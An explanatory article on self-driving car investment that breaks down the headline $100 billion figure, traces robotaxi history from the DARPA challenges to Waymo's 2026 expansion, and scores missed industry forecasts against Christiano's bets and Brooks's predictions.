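# Self-driving car investment and the limits of money in speeding up a technology

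## What a driverless car is and how the investment wave began

A driverless car is a road vehicle that a computer drives for a whole trip with nobody at the wheel. When it carries paying passengers, it is called a robotaxi. By November 2026, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running robotaxis in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

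The service arrived years later than companies had promised. The delay is puzzling because the field had most of what a new technology usually lacks. It had received more than $100 billion by 2021, according to an estimate that The Conversation repeated in 2023, and it had some of the best robotics researchers in the world. It also had working demonstrations. Robot cars drove themselves through mock city traffic in 2007, and by 2010 Google's had covered 140,000 miles of Californian road. Many well-informed people reasonably expected a product within a few years of these demonstrations.

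What did the money buy, what could it not buy or not buy any sooner, and do other expensive technologies, such as fusion energy and quantum computing, show the same pattern? The answers depend largely on the kind of obstacle. A technology is input-limited when the main obstacle is a shortage of something money can buy soon, such as staff, machines, tests or computing power. It is idea-limited when the main obstacle is a missing method or piece of understanding that nobody knows how to produce on demand.

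### What the car has to do

Engineers usually divide driving into several jobs, which a human driver does at once without noticing. A driverless car's computer has to sense its surroundings, locate the car on the road to within inches, predict what everyone else is about to do, plan a path, and then steer, brake and accelerate along it, repeating the cycle many times a second. Prediction is especially difficult because no instrument can measure what a wobbling cyclist intends to do.

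Most of these cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, as The Week explained in an overview in March 2024. Cameras see color and lettering, so they can read traffic lights and signs, but they give distance only indirectly. Radar bounces radio waves off objects, which yields distance and speed and works in rain and fog, though the picture is coarse. Lidar does something similar with laser pulses: the time each pulse takes to return gives a distance, and a great many of them together give a three-dimensional picture of the street. A detailed map, which the company makes beforehand by sending people out to drive the roads, supplies the lanes, curbs and signals that ought to be there. The car finds its own position by matching what it senses against the map. (Tesla is the well-known exception on sensors and relies on cameras alone.)

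None of this equipment is new. The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) listed video cameras, radar, a laser range finder and maps from manually driven vehicles. The parts have since become better and cheaper, but a lack of sensor types does not explain the delay.

### The six levels

The standard vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the car and aerospace industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts automation into six levels.

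| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or brakes for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions | Stays ready to take over when the system asks |
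| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions, and copes with its own failures | Nothing; anyone aboard is a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever and whenever a human could drive | Nothing |

The numbers look like marks for skill, and people often read them that way, but they describe a division of labor. A Level 2 car might cross a city without one mistake and it would still be Level 2, because its maker designed it on the assumption that a human was watching. If the human stops watching, he is still the driver, just a negligent one. The level also belongs to whichever feature is switched on and not to the car as such, so the same vehicle can be Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a parking garage. (SAE International would rather people did not say "self-driving" at all, and lists it among its deprecated terms. Hardly anyone has obeyed.)

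Whether the effort looks late or looks like a failure depends on the level it is judged against. The Week judged it against Level 5, which no system had reached, and cited Ragunathan Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, who thought Level 5 might never be possible. A robotaxi business needs only Level 4, provided the set conditions include places where people want to go.

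### One trip by taxi

Suppose a woman in San Francisco orders a robotaxi home from a restaurant at nine in the evening. The app accepts because the restaurant, her home, the hour and the weather all fall within the operational design domain, which is the range of places, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions in which the company designed the system to work. If she had asked to go to a town outside the service area, she would not have got a car.

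A regulator can also close part of that domain. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, saying its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Paoletto reported that in one incident three cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame; Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. Safety problems had already stopped its California freeway rides once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The woman could still have taken a Waymo home that month, but on slower streets.

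A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat. At an earlier stage of testing, a safety driver sits there, an employee who watches both the road and the software and takes control when something looks wrong. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. For ordinary cars, each testing phase must cover 50,000 miles. This is a modest requirement, since Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours, based on the weekly mileage in the company's *Advice, not control* (2026).

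If the trip is five miles long, it adds five driverless miles to the record. It would add none if a safety driver were in the seat or an owner were supervising a Level 2 system, however well the software drove. Writers have blurred this distinction from the beginning. The headline of Robohub's *Google self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) is wrong in this sense, because a backup driver was always behind the wheel, as AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) made clear.

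If a van stops suddenly ahead of a self-driving car, the software seems slow to react, and the safety driver brakes, that is a disengagement. The term covers any case where a human takes over from the driving system or the system hands over control. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined it more narrowly, as a failure of the technology or a case where safety required the driver to take control. Companies had to report their totals every year, and journalists and campaigners used the totals to rank them. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* cited an early Waymo filing of 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles, as evidence that the cars still needed drivers.

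California's DMV used to require companies to report how often safety drivers took over from the system. The figure is a poor measure of progress because it also depends on how nervous the driver is and how quiet the roads are. The DMV dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably.

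A driverless car carrying a passenger reaches roadworks that are not on the map, so it stops and requests help. A person elsewhere looks through its cameras and draws a path around the cones, which the car follows. A few streets on, the car stops again for a large object in its lane. The person sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. SAE International gives both situations as examples of remote assistance, in which a remote human supplies information or advice while the system does all the driving. If the human steered or braked in real time, that would be remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation.

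People dispute how clearly remote assistance differs from remote driving in practice. Waymo maintains that its assistants only answer requests, that they do not watch the cars continuously, and that the system can reject their advice. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every forty-odd cars, which is more than one person could steer. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they fall short of full remote control. If an assistant is wrong about the bag and the system accepts the advice, a human mistake has sent the car into an obstacle. Some of the assistants work in the Philippines, and Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) noted that members of Congress have begun to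 ask what risks that brings.

Last, if a part fails, a Level 3 system alerts a human to take over, but a Level 4 car has to deal with the failure itself, for example by switching on its hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and summoning help. SAE International calls this end state a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A car stopped this way can still obstruct other people. The Week reported that San Francisco's fire department logged 55 cases in six months of 2023 in which driverless cars interfered with rescue work, including one car that parked between a fire engine and a burning vehicle.

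### From desert races to robotaxis

People have been trying to build driverless cars for about a century. In 1925, according to The Week, a radio-controlled car went down Broadway and hit another vehicle. In the 1950s the Radio Corporation of America built a prototype highway with wires in the roadbed to control a car's steering and speed, but officials balked at the cost of up to $200,000 per lane-mile.

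The modern effort, which puts the intelligence in the car, took off with a set of prize races. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted autonomous vehicles for military use and offered $1 million to the team whose robot could cross the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None of the 15 finalists finished the race on March 13, 2004. On October 8, 2005, five teams completed a 132-mile desert course. The winner, from Stanford University, took 6 hours and 53 minutes (an average of about 19 miles an hour) and collected $2 million, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. Going from no finishers to five in 19 months was startling progress, and it did a lot to set expectations.

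The third race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic. It took place on November 3, 2007 at a former air base in Victorville, California. DARPA invited 35 of the 89 original applicants to the qualifying event. The robots had to merge, pass, park and get through intersections among other vehicles, some with human drivers and some without. Six teams finished. Carnegie Mellon's entry, Boss, crossed the line first after just over four hours, and Stanford's followed 19 minutes later. DARPA credits the event with "proving to the world that autonomous urban driving could become a reality". It did, but a few hours on a closed base could not show how often such a car would fail over a million miles of real streets, which a taxi company needs to know before it removes the human driver.

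Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, and made it public in October 2010. VentureBeat, citing the New York Times, reported that the cars had by then driven 140,000 miles with occasional human control, and that seven of them had driven 1,000 miles with no intervention. Thrun said deployment was more than eight years away, a more cautious estimate than much of what companies later promised.

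From about 2015, carmakers and ride-hailing firms rushed to invest. Uber planned to replace its human drivers, and its smaller rival Lyft also set up a self-driving unit. General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. Ford and later Volkswagen funded another start-up, Argo AI, while Hyundai and the parts maker Aptiv formed a joint venture called Motional. Google's project became Waymo, and Apple had its own car project.

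Companies retreated from self-driving cars in stages. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle. Uber sold its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in 2020, and Lyft had sold its own to Toyota by the end of 2021. The low point was 2022 and 2023. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which forced it to close, and turned to Level 2 and Level 3 systems. A year later, in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California took away Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers, and its chief executive resigned. Apple ended its self-driving car project early in 2024. Anthony Levandowski, one of the field's first engineers,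 said it would be hard to find another industry that had spent so much on research and delivered so little.

By then robotaxis were already available for hire in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and the Chinese city of Wuhan, and the business has grown again since 2024. In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, its highest monthly total in the state, according to the regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

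## What the hundred billion dollars consisted of

The $100 billion estimate measures investment in companies, and much of that money had little to do with teaching cars to drive. Most versions of the estimate trace back to tallies of business deals by the Brookings Institution in 2017 and the consulting firm McKinsey in 2021.

### The Brookings count

When Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* appeared in October 2017, nobody had published an estimate of the total. Companies do not list self-driving research separately in their accounts, so the researchers searched press articles, stock market filings and venture capital databases for deals announced between August 2014 and June 2017. They found more than 160, with announced values totaling nearly $80 billion. They presumed the true total was much higher, since many companies keep their investments secret and the search covered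 only sources in English.

A total of this kind includes a deal at its announced price even if the buyer never pays, and it counts the purchase of an existing company as if it were research spending.

Both weaknesses turned out to matter a great deal. Ausick, in *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years*, gave the total as about $76 billion and listed the largest items. The American chip company Qualcomm had agreed to buy NXP Semiconductors, a Dutch chipmaker, for $47 billion. Intel had agreed to buy Mobileye, an Israeli maker of camera-based driver-assistance systems, for $15.3 billion. Without those two deals, the total is:

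$76 billion − $47 billion − $15.3 billion = $13.7 billion

Two acquisitions made up 82% of the money, and the larger one, Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, was never completed. China had not approved the deal by July 2018, when Qualcomm (2018) announced that it had terminated the purchase and would pay NXP a $2 billion fee. According to Fortune (2018), which put the price at $44 billion, the White House said that December that President Xi Jinping was now open to approving the deal, but Qualcomm replied that the deadline had passed. NXP was in any case the largest supplier of chips to the car industry, and most of those chips went into cars with human drivers.

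Intel paid $15.3 billion for Mobileye, but the money went to Mobileye's shareholders in exchange for an existing business and did not in itself fund any new research.

The remaining $13.7 billion was also a mixture. Three German carmakers paid $3 billion for the digital mapping company HERE, and Intel put in another $390 million. Apple invested $1 billion in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, and General Motors invested $500 million in Lyft. Some of this money may have helped driverless cars (General Motors and Lyft planned to work on them together), but a ride-hailing company could equally spend it on discounts for passengers. Without these four items, less than $9 billion is left, including General Motors' $1 billion purchase of Cruise and Ford's $1 billion investment in Argo AI, which were both plainly about driverless cars.

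Brookings also thought investment seemed to accelerate after a turning point in 2016, and expected the 2018 figure to be well above $80 billion. But Qualcomm announced its bid in October 2016 and Intel in March 2017, so these two deals account for most of the acceleration.

### The McKinsey count

McKinsey's *Mobility’s future* covered a longer period and a much wider field. It found that investors had put nearly $330 billion into more than 2,000 companies since 2010. A combined $206 billion of this went to autonomous-vehicle technology and "smart mobility", which means services such as ride-hailing, car sharing and rental scooters.

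Ride-hailing companies received $83 billion, which McKinsey described as over 80% of all smart-mobility investment. Smart mobility therefore received between $83 billion and about $104 billion, which leaves between $102 billion and $123 billion of the combined total for autonomous-vehicle technology.

The $100 billion figure probably comes from a McKinsey report. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #22* took the figure from a Bloomberg article by Max Chafkin and noted that he had relied on the report for the financial data.

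Most of this smaller sum was not for driverless cars either. McKinsey's automation category included $51 billion for semiconductor companies and $36 billion for makers of driver-assistance components, the parts used for features such as automatic braking and lane keeping. The table also subtracts these amounts. It shows the result for three possible shares of ride-hailing within smart mobility, because McKinsey gave that share only as "over 80 percent".

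| Ride-hailing as a share of smart mobility | Smart mobility in total | Autonomous-vehicle technology | The same without chips and driver-assistance parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $104 billion | $102 billion | $15 billion |
| 90% | $92 billion | $114 billion | $27 billion |
| 100% | $83 billion | $123 billion | $36 billion |

Between $15 billion and $36 billion is left for driverless software, fitting it into vehicles, and everything else in the category. The range is wide because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers. The estimate also calls for caution because McKinsey sorted whole companies into groups, so money for a chipmaker counts as semiconductor investment even if some of its chips run driverless cars. McKinsey placed only about half of the 2,000 companies in a group. A few huge deals also dominate the data, with around 1% of transactions supplying more than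 half of the money for ride-hailing, semiconductors and driver-assistance components.

Total investment in autonomous driving peaked in 2017 and then fell sharply, according to McKinsey, before interest began to recover in mid-2019. Funding for the work that mattered most for robotaxis grew while the total was falling. Investment in autonomous-vehicle software was three times as high from 2018 onward as in 2014 to 2017, and investment in integrating the systems into vehicles was four times as high.

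### How writers changed the meaning of the figures

Journalists often repeated these totals as if they were research spending. In March 2018, McIntyre cited Brookings in *Will $80 Billion Investment in Self-Driving Cars Be a Waste?* (2018) and wrote that companies had spent over $80 billion "in research". Qualcomm had not paid for NXP by then, and never did. The Daily Upside cited McKinsey as finding that some $200 billion had gone into self-driving technology, but that figure includes money invested in ride-hailing apps with human drivers. Hagerty described Bloomberg's $100 billion as research and development.

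McKinsey found that venture capital and private equity firms had supplied 65% of the investment in its wider group of companies, technology companies 28%, and traditional carmakers 7%. The Week's statement that "auto and tech giants" had spent the $100 billion is therefore also doubtful.

### What developers spent

Deal totals also leave out what a parent company spends on a project from its own budget, as Google and Apple both did for years. Ausick cited an estimate that Google's parent spent $1.1 billion on self-driving technology from 2009 to 2015, and said it was probably too low.

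McKinsey estimated that since 2014 carmakers had allocated more than $200 billion to developing new vehicle technologies in-house, on top of what they invested in other companies. About 80% of that was for electrification, which left some $40 billion for automation, connectivity and smart mobility combined. McKinsey did not say how much of the $40 billion was for driverless cars, as opposed to driver assistance or better navigation screens.

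A more direct method is to estimate what the developers themselves spent. In *Money Pit*, an analysis for the technology news site The Information, Efrati (2020) estimated that 30 companies working on fully self-driving cars had spent at least $16 billion "over the past few years". Waymo, Cruise and Uber had spent half of it, and Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota most of the rest.

*Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*, which draws on the same analysis, reports that Waymo had spent about $3.5 billion, more than three times as much as Apple. Most of the industry's money appeared to go on engineers' salaries, road tests, collecting map data and the staff who monitored the tests. Equipping a prototype cost between $250,000 and $500,000. Waymo had up to 600 prototypes, so equipping them cost at most $300 million, less than a tenth of its spending. The list of companies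 did not include Tesla because its system needs a supervising driver.

The $16 billion is an outsider's minimum estimate, and it stops in early 2020, when several companies were still spending heavily. Uber had spent $2.5 billion on self-driving cars by September 2020, according to Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* (2020), and Argo AI raised $3.6 billion before it closed, according to CryptoRank. These figures suggest that developers had spent perhaps $20 billion to $50 billion on driverless cars by the end of 2021. The range is rough, but $100 billion would be hard to reach without counting acquisitions or driver-assistance parts.

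It was still a lot of money, though not by the standards of the car industry. Brookings cited a finding by the accounting firm PwC that five carmakers spent $46 billion on research and development in 2015 alone, nearly three times what Efrati's 30 companies had spent on driverless cars over several years.

### Investment since 2024

The largest sums for a single driverless car company came later. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, its biggest round until then, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2026 it raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026).

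Most of the $16 billion seems to have come from Waymo's parent, Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's share at $13 billion, which would leave about $3 billion from other investors. Waymo confirmed that Alphabet took part but did not disclose the amount.

In October 2026 Waymo borrowed money for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan led by the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. It had first sought about $3 billion. The interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). Waymo plans to use the loan to expand its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

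The two rounds and the loan total $26.6 billion for one company in two years, more than the $16 billion that Efrati's 30 companies had spent between them by early 2020.

Investment across the industry has also risen, but much less evenly than it appears from the totals. Vidal and Gupta (2026), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, counted $23.26 billion of private equity investment in autonomous vehicles between January 1 and April 28, 2026. That was more than in any full year since at least 2017, including 2025, when the total was $10.18 billion.

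Waymo's round accounts for 69% of the 2026 figure. The next largest deal, at $1.75 billion, was for Saronic Technologies, which makes unmanned boats. The other 52 deals totaled about $5.5 billion. Investors put $18.27 billion into American companies, and all but about $500 million of that went to Waymo and Saronic.

Uber, which sold its own self-driving unit in 2020, now invests in other companies' vehicles. It has committed close to $500 million to the robotaxi start-up Nuro, and part of that depends on Nuro reaching agreed milestones, according to Vimal (2026), *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro*. In March 2026 Uber said it would invest up to $1.25 billion in the electric carmaker Rivian through 2031, with plans for up to 50,000 robotaxis.

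No good running total covers all of this. The closest is in McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment*, which used a 2025 analysis to put disclosed investment in autonomous technology since 2010 at $231 billion, with ride-hailing and other shared transport counted separately. Adding S&P's 2026 figure (without the boats) and Waymo's loan gives more than $250 billion. But McKinsey had changed its categories since 2021, so the increase from its earlier count is not all new money, and there is no reason to think the larger total reflects research spending any more closely than the old one did.

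### Whether capital outpaced capability

A common verdict is that investors supplied money faster than engineers could turn it into a working service. The case for this looks overwhelming if the field had spent $100 billion by 2021 and produced only a few small robotaxi services, but it is weaker if the research cost a quarter or half of that.

The verdict still holds for the years up to about 2021. Efrati found that the 30 companies had little or no revenue. Even Waymo, which had spent the most, carried only about 1,500 riders a month in the suburbs of Phoenix, and most of its cars there still had a worker behind the wheel. Seven companies, several of them among the richest in the world, had done about 85% of the spending, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain their slow progress.

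Acquisitions can draw people and money into research even though the payments go to shareholders. When General Motors pays $1 billion for a start-up like Cruise, other engineers see that they could get rich by founding one, and venture capitalists see a way to get their money back. This is a good reason to treat the deal totals as a measure of how optimistic investors were, but not as a measure of research. An investor who thinks the $100 billion paid for engineering will underestimate what a given amount of engineering can achieve.

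Since 2024, the biggest investments have mostly come after the technology worked rather than before. By the time Waymo raised its $16 billion, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and it had given 15 million rides in 2025 alone. Elizabeth Todd, a private equity lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told S&P that such investors want growth and a way to sell within five to ten years, and may not wait for companies that are decades from earning revenue. Waymo is spending the new money mainly on adding cars and expanding to more cities, which money can achieve far more predictably than a better driving system.

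Revenue is still well below the investment. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

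## The promised dates and how late they were

Between 2012 and 2019, executives at many of the best-known companies that attracted this money announced when the public would get driverless cars, and most chose a year between 2019 and 2021. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) collects promises by Baidu, Ford, General Motors, Lyft, Toyota and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

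The table compares ten promises with what followed. The slip is the time between the date promised for a milestone and the date the company reached it. Where an executive named only a year, the slip is counted from the end of that year, which gives the shortest possible slip.

| Who and when | Promise | Due | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Sergey Brin), 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | September 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 | 3 years |
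| Baidu (Wang Jing), 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers | 2020 | Driverless taxis in Wuhan and Chongqing from August 2022, but no driverless car to buy | Narrower, and 19 months late |
| Toyota, 2015 | Cars that drive themselves on highways | About 2020 | A highway system that a driver must supervise, on sale in Japan from April 2021 | Narrower, and a few months late |
| Tesla (Musk), January 2025 | A paid service in Austin with no supervision | June 2025 | Service began on June 22 with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat | Narrower, but on time |
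| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford stopped funding Argo AI in 2022 | Never met |
| Lyft (John Zimmer), 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 | Never met |
| General Motors, 2018 | Mass-produced cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2019 | Cruise carried riders in cars that still had both; GM shut it down in 2024 | Never met |
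| Waymo, May 2018 | To buy up to 62,000 minivans | No final date | About 4,000 vehicles of all kinds in October 2026 | Never met |
| Tesla (Musk), April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | First robotaxi rides in 2025; still nowhere near a million | Almost 6 years so far |
| Waymo, November 2025 | Riders in Miami, Orlando, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio | 2026 | Riders in all five by February 24, 2026 | None |

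Google is the clearest case of a company that delivered roughly what it promised, but late. Its co-founder had been less cautious than Thrun, whose 2010 estimate of more than eight years proved right.

Ford, GM and Lyft gave up the projects behind their promises. Lyft's promise was probably the boldest, since it covered most rides on a national network. In June 2026, Waymo was still only planning to offer its cars through the Lyft app in Nashville, according to Byrom's *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers* (2026).

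Waymo's minivan order is harder to judge, because it was for "up to 62,000" vehicles and Waymo broke no promise by buying fewer. But the announcement persuaded people that a huge fleet was coming. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalled being excited by the news. He had been covering the field closely because he thought it was about to become a large business. Eight years after the announcement, Waymo's whole fleet is about 6% of 62,000.

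The most recent promise, Waymo's, is the only one that a company kept in full and on time. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes taking the human out of the car as a former technical feat that had become routine. The company was about to repeat in five cities what it had already done in five others, whereas Ford and GM had promised something that nobody had yet done. Some of Waymo's newer dates are still at risk. It aimed to start service in more than 20 cities during 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026), and in November it was running in 15 American cities.

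### A forecast that stayed a year away

Musk has forecast full autonomy so often that his predictions can be compared over time. In October 2014 he expected that by 2023 a driver could fall asleep and wake up at the destination. A year later he thought Tesla would have full autonomy in about three years. In May 2017 he said drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, and in November 2018 he expected full self-driving the next year. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he said some version of it would arrive by the end of that year.

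The earliest of these forecasts was the least wrong. After each miss, Musk allowed less time in his next forecast, when he should have learned to allow more. Eventually he was pushing the promised date back by a year every year.

### Ten cities by July 2023

Executives have products to sell, so their promises are a poor guide to what informed people believed. Bets made by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, are better evidence. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in 10 American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen such bets.

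He lost the bets. He had put the probability at 60% in April 2016, at 50 to 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. When the bets came due, he thought only Waymo's service in Phoenix might clearly count.

Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas (Associated Press, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026) on February 24, 2026, when it took its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. But Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) explained that riders in the four new cities needed an invitation, and the company was sending these out gradually.

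If "available" means that anyone can order a ride, the date is later. Nashville was open to everyone by the end of June, according to Byrom. Dallas followed on August 4, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and Houston by August 21, according to Taylor (2026), in *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston*. On October 14 the company opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, as it announced in another edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Together with San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, that makes eleven. (If Miami and Orlando had dropped their invitations by August, Houston was the tenth.)

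The delay was about two years and seven months if invited riders count, and a little over three years if they don't. Christiano had allowed just over seven years from April 2016, and it took about ten.

He did much better the second time. In July 2023 his median estimate was that the tenth city would come in two and a half years, around January 2026. By the looser test, it came in February 2026. This was partly luck, since he had first written two years and changed it within a minute of publishing. He offered the change as a sign of how unstable the estimate was.

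Some of his bets were stricter and required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. He expected that to take three and a half years, until about January 2027. That estimate now looks too optimistic. Bloomberg Law reported that Waymo's first zones in the three Texan cities covered 25 to 60 square miles each, while Houston covers more than 600.

### Whether the experts were fooled

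Christiano disputes the usual story that everyone was wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he talked to in 2016 thought a 50% chance was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He considered company valuations, vague headlines and Musk thin evidence of wild optimism. Even a modest chance of a very large business can justify a high valuation, so high valuations do not prove that investors expected success.

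This testimony is useful, but it comes from one man's acquaintances, and the people who accept a bet are the ones who disagree. Others besides Musk were also optimistic in public. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) charts twenty forecasts by major executives, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none as having come true. Lee, who had no cars to sell, also expected large-scale service soon. Most likely, many engineers had private doubts that seldom reached the announcements.

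The doubters won their money, but it does not follow that their probabilities were right. One standard way to score a forecast, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The ten cities did not arrive in time, so the scores are:

- 60%, Christiano's estimate in 2016: 0.6² = 0.36
- 35%, the middle of the 30 to 40% he later thought he should have given: 0.35² ≈ 0.12
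- 10%, a confident skeptic: 0.1² = 0.01

The skeptic wins easily, but the dozen bets count as little more than one, because they were all about nearly the same question. Christiano argued that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since the technology had matured enough by 2023 that the exact date depended on chance events such as the pandemic, which had badly hurt ride-hailing. He is not a neutral judge, but later events support him. Missing by three years in ten does not make a forecast crazy. In the summer of 2023 Cruise was also carrying passengers in several cities and preparing to open in more, a few months before the San Francisco accident stopped it.

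He also admitted that he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He concluded that he should have given more weight to the experts, who knew about obstacles they could not easily put into words.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, a roboticist who formerly ran a research group at MIT, is the skeptic with the best public record. On January 1, 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. These are the main ones on driverless cars:

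| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for cars in driverless mode | 2021 | None |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened around Phoenix in October 2020, without fixed stops |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, over larger areas | 2025 | Reached in 2026 |
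| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the rider wants, in one major US city | 2032 | Running in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

His prediction about ten cities was excellent. In 2018, when GM was promising cars without steering wheels for the following year, 2025 must have sounded gloomy. But correctly predicting that something won't happen before a certain date is easier than keeping a promise that it will. The prediction fails only if the thing comes early, so anyone who chooses a distant enough date will seem right for a long time.

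Driverless taxis that stop wherever the rider wants came earlier than Brooks predicted. He acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years before his date. He doesn't treat it as a plain miss because remote staff help the cars, which he says is not what people meant by driverless in 2018, and because the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would. In 2025 he took two dozen rides, and Waymo rarely dropped him right at his house.

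Brooks's complaint about the stops is fair, since the prediction concerned stopping anywhere. His complaint about remote help is weaker, because SAE International allows remote assistance at Level 4. By that standard, his date for the milestone that matters most to a taxi customer was too late by most of a decade. His date for the first service was also a little too late, if the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city.

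In March 2025 he predicted that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States and that "No one else matters." In January 2026 he repeated this and added that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. He had good reasons to doubt Tesla. It had promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, then cut the target to doubling its fleet, which would have meant about 60 cars. It had also said it would expand to six more metropolitan areas that year, but it reached none of them on the terms it described.

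Less than a year later, Brooks's dismissal of Tesla looks much weaker. He thought the company was years away from any realistic use of a taxi without a steering wheel and would not have been surprised if it never happened, but Tesla added such cars to its Austin service on September 3, 2026. By November it was running cars without a safety monitor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, though its total of 3.3 million unsupervised miles is less than Waymo's fleet drives in a week. Brooks could still be right that Tesla will not decide the outcome. But his confidence rested partly on Musk's record of missed dates, and a company that repeatedly misses its dates can still deliver the technology later.

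### Where the dates came from

Part of the error came from demonstrations. Anyone who extrapolated from the rapid progress in the desert races would have expected a product soon. Companies also choose which runs to show. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself. According to Rinehart, an engineer later testified that he had helped stage the video with Musk's full knowledge, and that the car had crashed.

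Musk understood the difference between a good demonstration and a safe product. In May 2017 he pointed out that nobody should be comfortable sleeping in a car that works 99.9% of the time, but he still forecast that a car safe enough to sleep in was two years away.

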